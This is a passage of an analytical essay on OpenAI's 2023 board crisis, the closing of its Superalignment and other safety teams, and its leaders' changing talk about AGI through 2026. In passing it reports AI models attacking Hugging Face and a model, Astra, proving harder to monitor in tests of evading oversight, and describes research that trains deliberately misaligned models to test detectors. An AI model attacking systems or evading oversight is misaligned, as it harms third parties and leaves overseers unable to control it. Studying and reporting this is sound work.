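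He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Such a majority became possible after several directors left during 2023 for unrelated reasons. According to Reuters, he said at the trial in May 2026 that he had spent about a year gathering evidence and had discussed the idea "for a long time" with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. In the deposition he had rejected the word "planning", because for most of that time he didn't think he could succeed.

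Sutskever also had a personal grievance. He believed Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run.

### The memos

Sutskever's main memo was 52 pages long, and he wrote a separate memo criticising Brockman. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI* (2026), a summary of the *New Yorker* investigation, gives a figure of roughly seventy pages of office messages, personnel documents and commentary, perhaps because it counts more than one document.

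On the first page of his memo, Ilya Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of pitting them against one another. He thought the board should fire Altman. He sent the memo in a self-deleting email only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, who had asked for it. He feared that if Altman heard about the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

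The parts lawyers went through in the deposition are mostly about management. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Amodei's conditions for staying at OpenAI, and accused him of subtly retaliating against Murati after she gave him critical feedback. In a section on safety, Sutskever alleged that Altman had lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior company lawyer, thought about the Deployment Safety Board, a group that reviewed new models before release. The allegation concerned GPT-4 Turbo.

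This evidence was weaker than the directors may have realised. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever had not asked Kwon about the safety allegation or spoken to several other people who could have confirmed her stories. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He admitted that he had not known whether GPT-4 Turbo went through the safety review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but that no new facts had changed his view.

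Murati testified at the trial that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). When a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no. This appears to be the episode behind the most serious safety allegation, which now has a first-hand witness under oath. Her testimony is still one person's account of a conversation, and she now runs a competing company. But she supported Altman's return in 2023, so it is hard to dismiss her as an old enemy.

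In *OpenAI #12*, Zvi Mowshowitz responded to Hagey's account of the firing by arguing that either the board had a fiduciary duty to fire Altman or its members were lying about what happened. The deposition suggests a third possibility, that honest directors relied on a file nobody had checked. I think Mowshowitz is still closer to right than this implies, because the directors had evidence of their own. Hao reports that they had already found Altman less than forthcoming about several matters, including a breach of the safety board's procedures.

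### Safety or personalities?

Brockman told Stratechery in September 2026 that the firing resulted from interpersonal tensions that had built up and that OpenAI's leaders had not dealt with early enough. If you look at the details, he said, "it's not the more interesting technological things". He also saw no direct causal link with ChatGPT's success, although he thought everyone felt the stakes more as the technology advanced.

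Brockman isn't a neutral witness. Sutskever had written a memo against him, and the directors removed him from the board the day they fired Altman. According to The Verge's *The blip* (2026), Brockman testified that they told him in an eight-minute call and gave no reason. He resigned soon afterwards. An explanation based on neglected tensions also means he doesn't have to say whether the directors were right about anything.

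The rival explanation is that OpenAI split over safety and speed. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence* attributes the firing to years of tension between people alarmed by AI's power and people who saw a chance for profit and prestige. In The Atlantic, Hao and Warzel reported that Sutskever grew more worried about the mission as Altman and Brockman pushed for more commercial products, and that the release of GPT-4 frustrated the alignment team.

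The staff were clearly divided in this way, but that division explains the directors' vote less well. Fortune (2026) reported that Toner testified in 2026 that there was "no one single cause" and pointed to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed as interim chief executive that weekend, denied that a specific disagreement about safety was behind the vote. Sutskever thought Altman was slowing research down.

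The directors don't look much like a united safety faction either. In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. She later said Altman lied to other directors to try to force her off the board over it. Sutskever thought the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and at one point he supported asking her to leave, though weeks later he voted with her to remove Altman.

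Brockman is therefore right that much of the quarrel was about who had said what to whom, but he leaves out why this mattered to a board. In May 2024 Toner said that after years of such incidents all four directors "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us", according to Fortune (2024). Part-time directors can't inspect a model themselves, so they need to believe the chief executive when he tells them that somebody has checked it. The evidence suggests that the dispute was about trust, including whether the directors could trust Altman on safety. There is much less evidence that they wanted OpenAI to slow down.

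### "Consistent with the mission"

After the firing, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in effect, that letting it be destroyed would be consistent with the mission, though he remembered her putting it more directly.

There was a serious argument for her position, whether or not she spelled it out in the meeting. Under the Charter, the directors' duty was to humanity, and they could only fulfill it if they got honest information. A laboratory that may be close to AGI and nobody can oversee might do more harm than no laboratory. OpenAI had set up its nonprofit board so that directors could act on reasoning like this.

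Outsiders had wondered whether anyone would use this power. Less than two months before the firing, the journalist Casey Newton asked Toner on stage whether she would stop OpenAI's work on AGI if she had to. She demurred, he recalled in Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*.

Destroying OpenAI that week would have been a bad idea, even if Toner was right that the mission might sometimes require it. Microsoft had offered to hire everyone, so if OpenAI collapsed, the same researchers would likely build the same technology under Altman at a company with ordinary shareholders and no Charter. Sutskever similarly could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with Toner, but at that point his answer was "definitely" no.

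Sutskever testified that the directors also talked to Dario and Daniela Amodei that Saturday or Sunday about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. He didn't know which side had proposed it. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended very quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

This may be the closest OpenAI has come to doing what the stop-and-assist clause describes, although Sutskever didn't mention the clause in connection with the talks. He objected to giving up OpenAI to a rival with a reputation for caution, which is striking because he had burned an effigy of a dangerous AGI. Asked why he objected, he said, "I just didn't want to."

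### Why 745 people signed

On Monday 20 November, the staff sent the board an open letter saying they might resign and join Altman at Microsoft unless all the directors stepped down and reinstated him and Brockman. City AM's *OpenAI employees threaten mass exodus unless board resigns* reported about 500 signatures, and *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*, from the same day, reported more than 730. In the end, about 745 of 770 employees, or 97%, signed.

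Sutskever was one of them. He had worked with the staff for years but misjudged them, not expecting them to feel strongly either way about Altman's removal.

The letter's signers appealed to the mission, telling the directors that they were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and lacked care for "our mission and employees". Many of them may have meant it. On the build-first view, OpenAI needed to reach AGI first, and its ability to do so depended mostly on its people. If the board was about to drive those people away, then on this view it was wrecking the mission, even if it said it was doing its duty.

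Sutskever's signature is the best evidence for this explanation. He testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed, and he plainly hadn't signed out of admiration for Altman. He also said he wasn't worried about losing his shares, but he still owns some and thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers, so he had reasons not to embarrass the company.

If most signers reasoned as he did, they believed strongly in the mission, but it had come to mean that this particular team should build AGI. They cared much less about the nonprofit's control, since they were threatening to move to a company without it. This needn't have contradicted the Charter, since OpenAI had accepted there that somebody else might build AGI. But many of them probably didn't want to go to Microsoft. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*, which relays reporting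 by Business Insider, describes staff who thought Microsoft was slow and bureaucratic. If they were bluffing about leaving, their threat didn't show that they would be happy to work without a Charter.

Employees had a strong financial reason to sign, whatever they believed. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the firing had put this sale in doubt. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell expected either no sale or a lower price. The South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that some investors were considering valuing their holdings at zero, which it said seemed designed to pressure the board. After Altman returned, The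 Information reported that the sale was on again.

Investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, possibly more. Shared equally among 770 employees, that would be about $1.3 million each, though former staff and other shareholders could sell too. Hagey said in a discussion summarised by TWiT, a podcast network, that employees stood to make millions of dollars each and assumed their shares would be worthless without Altman. One employee told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that millions in equity were at stake.

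That employee is one anonymous person, and the rest of this evidence shows that staff had a motive, not that they acted on it. But the motive was so large that it is hard to believe it made no difference. If money was the main reason, the mission gave way to money in the situation where OpenAI had most explicitly promised that the mission would come first. The employees had agreed to lose money for the mission, but the board hadn't shown them that this loss would serve it, and without that explanation even a devoted employee might refuse to give up a million dollars.

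A breakdown of the signers by how much stock they held would help separate the two explanations. If new employees with almost no stock signed as readily as the veterans, money would look less important.

Loyalty fits the behaviour of the people who left first. Brockman, Pachocki and two other researchers resigned on the Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. Brockman expected to start a new AI company with Altman. They took a risk, whereas most signers only said they "may choose to resign". Over the weekend employees posted the line "OpenAI is nothing without its people" across social media, which suggests loyalty to one another at least as much as to Altman. Someone who felt this way would see the mission as something colleagues shared and could take to another company. Amodei's group had reached much the same conclusion in 2020, when they took their own version of the mission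 to Anthropic.

Peer pressure probably influenced the later signatures most. Few people want to be among the last few dozen holdouts when their colleagues can see who has signed, and Toner later said that many employees had feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman. Signing also became safer as the numbers grew, because no board could punish 700 people. An employee who privately agreed with the directors would have had little to gain by refusing. The first few hundred signatures are therefore better evidence of what people believed than the last hundred, and we can't infer from the 97% who signed how many of the staff thought the board was wrong.

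## The safety teams built for AGI and their closure

The staff revolt put Altman back in charge, but Sutskever never returned to work after the firing, which left OpenAI's most ambitious safety team, Superalignment, without one of its two leaders. He and Jan Leike had started the team in July 2023, four months before the firing. OpenAI closed it in May 2024. By February 2026, OpenAI had also closed two smaller groups it had set up with AGI in mind, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment.

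A company has to pay for a team's salaries and computing power, so a team is better evidence of what the company believes than a slogan is. But closing the team doesn't prove that the company has dropped the belief, since the members may continue the same work under another manager.

### A four-year plan for superintelligence

OpenAI gave itself four years, until mid-2027, to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever wrote that superintelligence seemed far off but "could arrive this decade". They targeted superintelligence rather than AGI because they didn't know how fast AI would advance and wanted to prepare for the harder case.

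OpenAI's existing methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, would fail with a system much smarter than people, because people couldn't reliably judge its answers. The team's solution was to build an AI alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then use vast amounts of computing to put it to work on aligning stronger systems. That required three steps:

- Train the automated researcher. AI systems would help people evaluate other AI systems, and the team would study how good behaviour carries over to tasks that nobody can check.
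- Check the result, with automated searches for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the model.
- Check the checks, by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the searches caught them.

The last step addresses the gap in Sutskever's effigy ceremony, which assumed that OpenAI had already caught its AGI lying. The answer is incomplete, because a model trained to misbehave may be easier to catch than one that became deceptive without anyone intending it. But it was a real research plan with a demanding standard for success, since OpenAI would have to convince other machine-learning and safety researchers that it had solved the problem.

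### The promise of 20%

OpenAI promised to back the plan with computing power, pledging "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 to the problem of aligning superintelligence, which it expected many teams to work on, and not specifically to the Superalignment team. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from the same month, Leike also said the 20% was for "this effort". The pledged amount would become a smaller share of OpenAI's total computing power as the company bought more chips.

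Nobody told the team how OpenAI would calculate the 20%, according to a source quoted by Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. The source gave three possible readings. To see how far apart they are, suppose that OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing a year by July 2023 and that its total doubled every year:

| Reading of the promise | Units in each of the four years | Share of all computing, first year | Share of all computing, fourth year |
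|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20% | 2.5% |
| 5% every year | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 1% for three years, then the rest | 1, 1, 1, 17 | 1% | 2.1% |

Under the first reading, researchers would get four times as much in total as under either of the others. Under the last, OpenAI could provide almost nothing in the first year and still be on schedule.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20%. It received far less through OpenAI's ordinary quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Murati was among the people who made the decisions. In December 2023, the team published an experiment in which a weaker AI model successfully controlled a stronger one, a small-scale version of people controlling superintelligence.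 But a source said that the shortage of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

The team was very probably short of computing. Kahn's six sources were anonymous, and most research teams think they deserve more computing than they get. But six is a lot for a team this size, and Leike made the same complaint under his own name. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise had more than three years left and other teams' work could count towards it. Still, if OpenAI intended to deliver most of the computing later, it had little reason to refuse the team's requests and then close the team.

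Five of the sources said that the chip shortage got worse after the attempt to remove Altman, when Sutskever, the only person on the team with enough influence to get it chips, lost that influence. Another source said the team had struggled from the start. If so, OpenAI was already failing to provide the promised chips while using that promise to recruit researchers, and the attempt to remove Altman explains little of the shortage.

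### "Learn to feel the AGI"

Leike posted the words "I resigned" on 15 May 2024 and explained why two days later, in a post quoted in Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. He wrote that he had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world to do this research. But he had disagreed with its leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, until they reached "a breaking point". His team had spent months "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing resources. At OpenAI, he wrote, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

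He ended by telling the colleagues he was leaving behind to "learn to feel the AGI" and to act with the gravitas appropriate to their work (Goldman, 2024). He said he believed they could "ship" the cultural change OpenAI needed and that he was counting on them.

Sutskever's slogan had sounded like a celebration at the holiday party, but Leike used it as a criticism. People who really expect their company to build a machine that can outthink everyone won't put the next product launch first and leave controlling it to a small team that is short of chips. Those who do presumably haven't taken in what they are building, so Leike told them to "learn" to feel it. He also used "ship", the software industry's word for releasing a product, to ask his colleagues to put the effort into caution that they already put into launches.

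A colleague who accepted the build-first argument could feel the AGI as strongly as Leike did and conclude that OpenAI should hurry. Leike's argument from the slogan to caution also needed the premise that OpenAI didn't know how to control what it was building. OpenAI had said so when it announced his team, writing that it had no solution for steering a superintelligent AI or preventing it from "going rogue".

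Altman and Brockman replied that they were grateful to Leike and that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They wanted a "very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean much more testing of models already in development and less theory about future ones. That approach has a good argument behind it, since researchers who theorise about superintelligence may be studying a system unlike the one that eventually gets built. But it doesn't cover the case Superalignment was created to address, an AI so capable that people can't judge its test results.

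OpenAI told the remaining members of the team, about 25 people, that it was moving them to other jobs in the company.

### Kokotajlo's count

In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until that April, estimated that nearly half the staff working on long-term AGI risk had left. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 16 of about 30 such people remained. These seem to be an insider's rough figures, as Goldman mentions no list or method. Kokotajlo no longer worked at OpenAI when he gave them, but he still had friends there who did this work.

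Goldman names Sutskever, Leike and eight others who left, including the co-founder John Schulman. With Kokotajlo, that makes 11 of the 14 departures. The starting total of 30 is more doubtful, because Superalignment alone still had about 25 members after its two leaders resigned. Kokotajlo may have left out people doing similar work elsewhere in the company, in which case the proportion who left was lower.

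He said people were "individually giving up" rather than staging a coordinated walkout. He suspected many shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and unprepared for it. He also described a chilling effect on people who tried to publish research on AGI's risks, as communications and lobbying staff gained more say over what was appropriate.

An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems", believed in its scientific approach to risk and considered rigorous debate crucial. In the statement Goldman quotes, the spokesperson did not dispute Kokotajlo's numbers.

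Some leading researchers would say that OpenAI lost little by closing the teams. Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun all thought that AI's threat to humanity was overhyped and that AGI was decades away. OpenAI couldn't easily make the same argument, because it had told the public that superintelligence might arrive by 2030 and might cause human extinction.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

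Miles Brundage led the AGI Readiness team, which worked on policies to help OpenAI and society prepare for AGI. Fortune (2024) reported that he left in October 2024, after more than six years, to continue his work with fewer constraints. OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its members.

In his farewell post, Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. He added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He treated being on track to be ready in time as a separate question and was less definite about it, though he thought the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career.

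OpenAI's leaders may have agreed with Brundage that the company wasn't ready for AGI and still closed the team responsible for preparing it. They could have thought that other teams would do this work better. But Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage, told staff when she resigned that she couldn't see a place at OpenAI for her to continue this kind of policy research.

The Mission Alignment team's job was to promote OpenAI's mission to the public and to the company's own employees. Altman announced it on 25 September 2024, the day Murati said she was leaving, and put Joshua Achiam in charge. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had moved the team's seven members to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". According to Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief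 Futurist’*, Achiam described his new role as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. This description repeats the company's mission and gives little detail about his daily work. He had resigned by the end of July.

Mission Alignment had little in common with Superalignment, though Gizmodo suggested it was the successor. Superalignment did technical research on controlling AI, while Mission Alignment tried to keep people committed to a purpose. Mission Alignment's closure is therefore better evidence about the mission than about safety research, for which it is weak evidence, because OpenAI decided that it no longer needed a dedicated team to explain to its staff what the company was for.

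### Relocation or decline

OpenAI arguably moved its safety work into other teams and then expanded it. Kokotajlo himself said that some former Superalignment researchers had gone to teams where they could work on similar projects. OpenAI also wrote down rules that apply whichever team does the work. Under the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on catastrophic risks, a group of leaders from across OpenAI recommends safeguards for powerful models, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs safeguards even during development.

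In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson replied in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson said that separate leaders handled cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, and that all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

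The two sides disagree more about what to call the arrangement than about the arrangement itself. As The Next Web notes, a central safety team can become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on, and experts who sit with the engineers may catch problems earlier. But when the experts are spread out, each can more easily miss a danger that falls between their fields, and outsiders have more trouble knowing who should have spoken up.

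OpenAI has published a lot about safety since then. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, describes stronger monitoring, alignment and security work. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, covers how to contain models during research, test and monitor them inside the company, and prevent misuse after release. The company's safety news page lists nine items dated between 7 October and 9 November 2026. One is about detecting misaligned models, while others cover protections for teenagers and the use of AI for deception. The safety programme is active, but much of it concerns products that people already use.

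The new monitoring adds about 20% to OpenAI's compute use, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). The figure matches the 2023 promise by coincidence, since that promise was to support research on controlling much stronger models, not to monitor today's.

Superalignment's central idea, automating alignment research, has survived. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that this system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". Alignment was the reason to build such a system in 2023, but by 2026 it was one of several uses for one that will also make AI more capable. OpenAI will have to decide how much to use the system for each purpose.

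Headcounts would help distinguish relocation from decline if they covered the same kind of work each year. Kokotajlo's 30 people were about 4% of OpenAI's 770 staff in November 2023. By October 2026 the company had about 8,000 staff, so it would need more than 300 people on long-term AGI risk to keep the same proportion. If it had 100, their number would have more than tripled while their share of the staff fell to a little over 1%. Those figures would support both a claim by OpenAI that safety work had grown and a claim by Leike that it had become an even lower priority.

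It would also help to know what the 25 former Superalignment members worked on next. If most were still studying how to supervise systems smarter than people, OpenAI only changed the organisation chart. But if most were making ChatGPT refuse harmful requests, their work was useful, but OpenAI had dropped the harder problem. Computing budgets could also be evidence of which happened, if OpenAI separated research on future systems from the cost of monitoring current ones.

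Even a large safety staff may have little power. Several senior people left in the summer of 2026, including Heidecke, Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites a Wired report of a messy reorganisation of the alignment teams. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* reports that the three said their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, while OpenAI said they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information.

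The best evidence that safety staff still had some power is the delay to Astra, a new model. OpenAI said in August that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules and slowed the model's development until it had better safeguards. This must have set OpenAI back in a close race, and it happened after the July reorganisation. But OpenAI had released Astra by late October, and its own rules allow senior management to reject the safety group's advice. A list of the times management did so would be better evidence of who has power than the names of the teams.

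## What OpenAI's leaders have said about AGI since 2023

As OpenAI closed the teams it had set up for AGI, its leaders also changed how they talked about it. In early 2023 the company wrote that AGI could "elevate humanity". Alex Heath reported for The Verge that in December 2024 Altman guessed OpenAI would reach AGI sooner than most people thought and that "it will matter much less". Altman added that many of the safety concerns OpenAI had raised would not come "at the AGI moment".

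In its Charter, OpenAI worried about a careless race in the last stage before AGI. If the danger comes only later, with superintelligence, OpenAI can reach AGI and carry on much as before.

### From "we know how" to "not a super useful term"

On 6 January 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Now Knows How To Build AGI, Says Altman*, he said the company was already aiming beyond AGI, at superintelligence. Two weeks later, when rumours spread online that OpenAI had secretly built AGI, he told people to calm down and wrote, "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it" (Fortune, 2025).

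That August, when a CNBC interviewer asked Altman about the newly released GPT-5, he replied that AGI was "not a super useful term", according to Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI* (2025), a copy of CNBC's story. Much of the industry was then backing away from the term. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had predicted in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years, but by August he was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. Altman also had his own reason to drop the term, because GPT-5 had disappointed many users and would look worse if judged against AGI.

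Altman still seems confident in the technology. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported his forecast a month later in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*. In October, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, Altman described OpenAI's aim as "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence", as if the differences hardly mattered.

### The Microsoft clause

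The differences used to matter a great deal to Microsoft because, under its partnership agreements with OpenAI, it would lose commercial access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The nonprofit's board would decide when that had happened. The newsletter enlightenedspectator describes these terms and puts Microsoft's investment at $13 billion or more.

The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft protected the mission by preventing any investor from owning rights to the most powerful system OpenAI ever built. It also gave the two companies opposite interests in how AGI was defined, because a lower bar would let OpenAI free itself from Microsoft sooner. Altman's prediction of an early and unremarkable AGI may have been sincere, but it also suited OpenAI's interests under the contract.

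The Charter-like definition in the 2019 contract was open to interpretation. The Information later reported that an agreement between the companies defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profits. Profits can be measured, but they have little to do with general intelligence. This definition might include a narrow system that was very good at selling advertisements, and would exclude one that could do every job in the world if OpenAI gave it away.

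In October 2025, alongside OpenAI's recapitalisation, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if the panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI. This removed most of what OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration. According to Brockman, AGI was no longer a contractual trigger by September 2026.

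### "Basically" built

Around December 2025, Altman proposed on the Big Technology Podcast that everyone agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by". According to Windows Central, he said people had never defined AGI, remarked "okay, fine, we built AGIs", and named superintelligence as the next thing to discuss.

In early 2026 Altman told *Forbes* for a profile that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he took this back, as The Verge noted in *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. "I meant that as a spiritual statement, not a literal one," he said, adding that AGI would still need "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs". iTiger's *Sam Altman's Expanding Empire* reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, thought declaring AGI was not up to him or Altman, and under the October terms it was not.

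It is hard to say what a spiritual statement about a machine's abilities would mean. Altman may have meant that he now felt the outcome was settled, even though much of the work remained. But a company that still needs many breakthroughs can't be sure how close it is, because nobody has made those discoveries yet.

Brockman was more specific that spring when Kantrowitz asked him, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, whether he agreed with Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AGI had been achieved. Brockman put OpenAI at "70-80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years. In 2019 he had said that ideas were missing, but now he thought OpenAI had "definitively answered" whether models trained mainly on text could get to AGI.

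He also came close to offering a test, saying that AGI would arrive when AI could handle almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. It would still be "jagged", superhuman at some things and surprisingly bad at others. This test leaves out physical work, so it is easier to meet than the Charter's definition if much of the economy's valuable work happens away from a screen. He admitted that there was not yet a scientific way to decide what counts as AGI. He said that if somebody had shown him the current systems five years earlier, he would have recognised them as what OpenAI had been talking about.

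### A personal AGI for everyone

Altman's new operating principles, published that April, were more about who would control AI than when it would arrive. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) made the same point in its headline, "Less AGI, more power question". Altman described two possible futures, one in which a handful of companies control superintelligence and one in which power is decentralised among people. He thought the second was much better.

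Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, turned this into a plan on 8 June. They divided OpenAI's history into three phases: research towards AGI, then products, and now an effort to make advanced AI cheap and useful for everyone. They named three goals:

- Build an automated AI researcher. They believed that by March 2028 AI systems might do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research alongside its staff.
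- Speed up scientific progress and economic growth, and share the gains widely.
- Give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI".

The last goal would have sounded strange to the founders. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman worried that Musk might control "the AGI", as though there would be only one. In the 2026 plan, AGI is something each person has. But Altman and Pachocki also write about a "transition to the post-AGI world", which makes AGI sound like a turning point in history.

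They emphasize human agency, people's ability to choose and pursue their own aims. "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want," they write, because it would be unfulfilling and dangerous. They want people to set the direction, make the trade-offs and decide what is worth doing.

This fits awkwardly with the first goal and with the Charter's "highly autonomous systems". Altman and Pachocki expect AI research done by AI to determine the pace of progress within a few years, and people may not be able to direct work they can no longer follow. As a partial answer, the two leaders want an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when safety research falls behind. But they don't say which decisions people must keep, or how OpenAI would notice that it had handed too many of them to AI.

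In July Altman gave two interviews that Chinese outlets summarised. *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026) reports that he said in one that humanity was already in the singularity, the period in which AI drives runaway technological change, and that the singularity had no single tipping point. He considered "AI authoritarianism", in which a few people or companies control the technology, the greatest current danger. *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* (龙) reports that he said in the other that AGI was very near and that GPT-5.6, OpenAI's latest model, was close to the threshold. About seven months earlier, he had told Big Technology that AGI had already gone by.

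### "Welcome to the AGI era"

In August, Altman said he expected that by the end of 2026 OpenAI would have an internal system it would call AGI. Around the same time, he dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term" on the Sources podcast, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Presenting it to reporters, Brockman said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, left users to judge for themselves whether Astra qualified, and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes The New Stack's account of what he said when asked whether this was a formal declaration. With the contractual trigger gone, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He thus avoided making the claim official,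 using the same word, "spiritual", that Altman had used to withdraw an earlier one.

His claim had some basis, though. In April he had tied AGI to computer tasks, and Astra's main new ability was operating a computer as a person would, by filling in forms and moving between programs. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that Astra also scored 66% on the standard set-up of ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With extra software tools, Astra scored 99.9%.

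OpenAI could have provided more direct evidence. Its Charter defines AGI in terms of economic work, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* pointed out that the company left one of its own benchmarks of such work out of the launch. OpenAI may have had an innocent reason for leaving it out.

Reporters disagreed about what Astra had to do to count as AGI. Forlini wrote that OpenAI had once defined AGI as doing "all" economically valuable work, but the Charter says "most". The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) used a looser definition, systems generally smarter than humans. An expert interviewed by Information Age doubted that anyone could judge the claim that AGI had arrived without a stable definition and a way to measure it.

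The claim could mean that the stop-and-assist clause no longer applies, because no rival can build AGI first if OpenAI already has. Brockman did not draw that conclusion, and OpenAI would have trouble relying on it while calling AGI a spiritual concept. But the possibility is a good reason for OpenAI to say which definition of AGI it uses for the Charter.

### A tool, and more than one of them

In an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery contrasted OpenAI's matter-of-fact announcement with its competitors' and asked Brockman whether he really thought of AI as a tool, "as opposed to, like, creating God", or whether that was marketing. Brockman said the tool description reflected a deep value. In his view, people matter because they are human and have feelings, not only because they can do tasks, so human judgment, oversight and control must last forever. He also said the team spent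 a lot of time on how to present its work, including whether to talk about AI "like it's a person" or like a tool.

The best argument for calling agents tools is that it keeps people responsible for how they use them. Brockman had told Kantrowitz that if your AI agent breaks a website and harms a customer, it is your fault, not the agent's. If people start treating agents as colleagues, it becomes easier to blame the agents. But calling Astra a tool only describes how OpenAI wants people to use it, and doesn't make the model controllable. Most tools don't need much trust, but at the Astra launch Mia Glaese told reporters that models which do more on their own have to be easier to trust. OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight.

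On 29 October Altman appeared on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison, in an episode titled *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*. He said the field hadn't done a great job of explaining why AI's possible harms were worth it. He said people hear about a future with no job, no control over their lives and "a crazy surveillance state" to keep AI safe.

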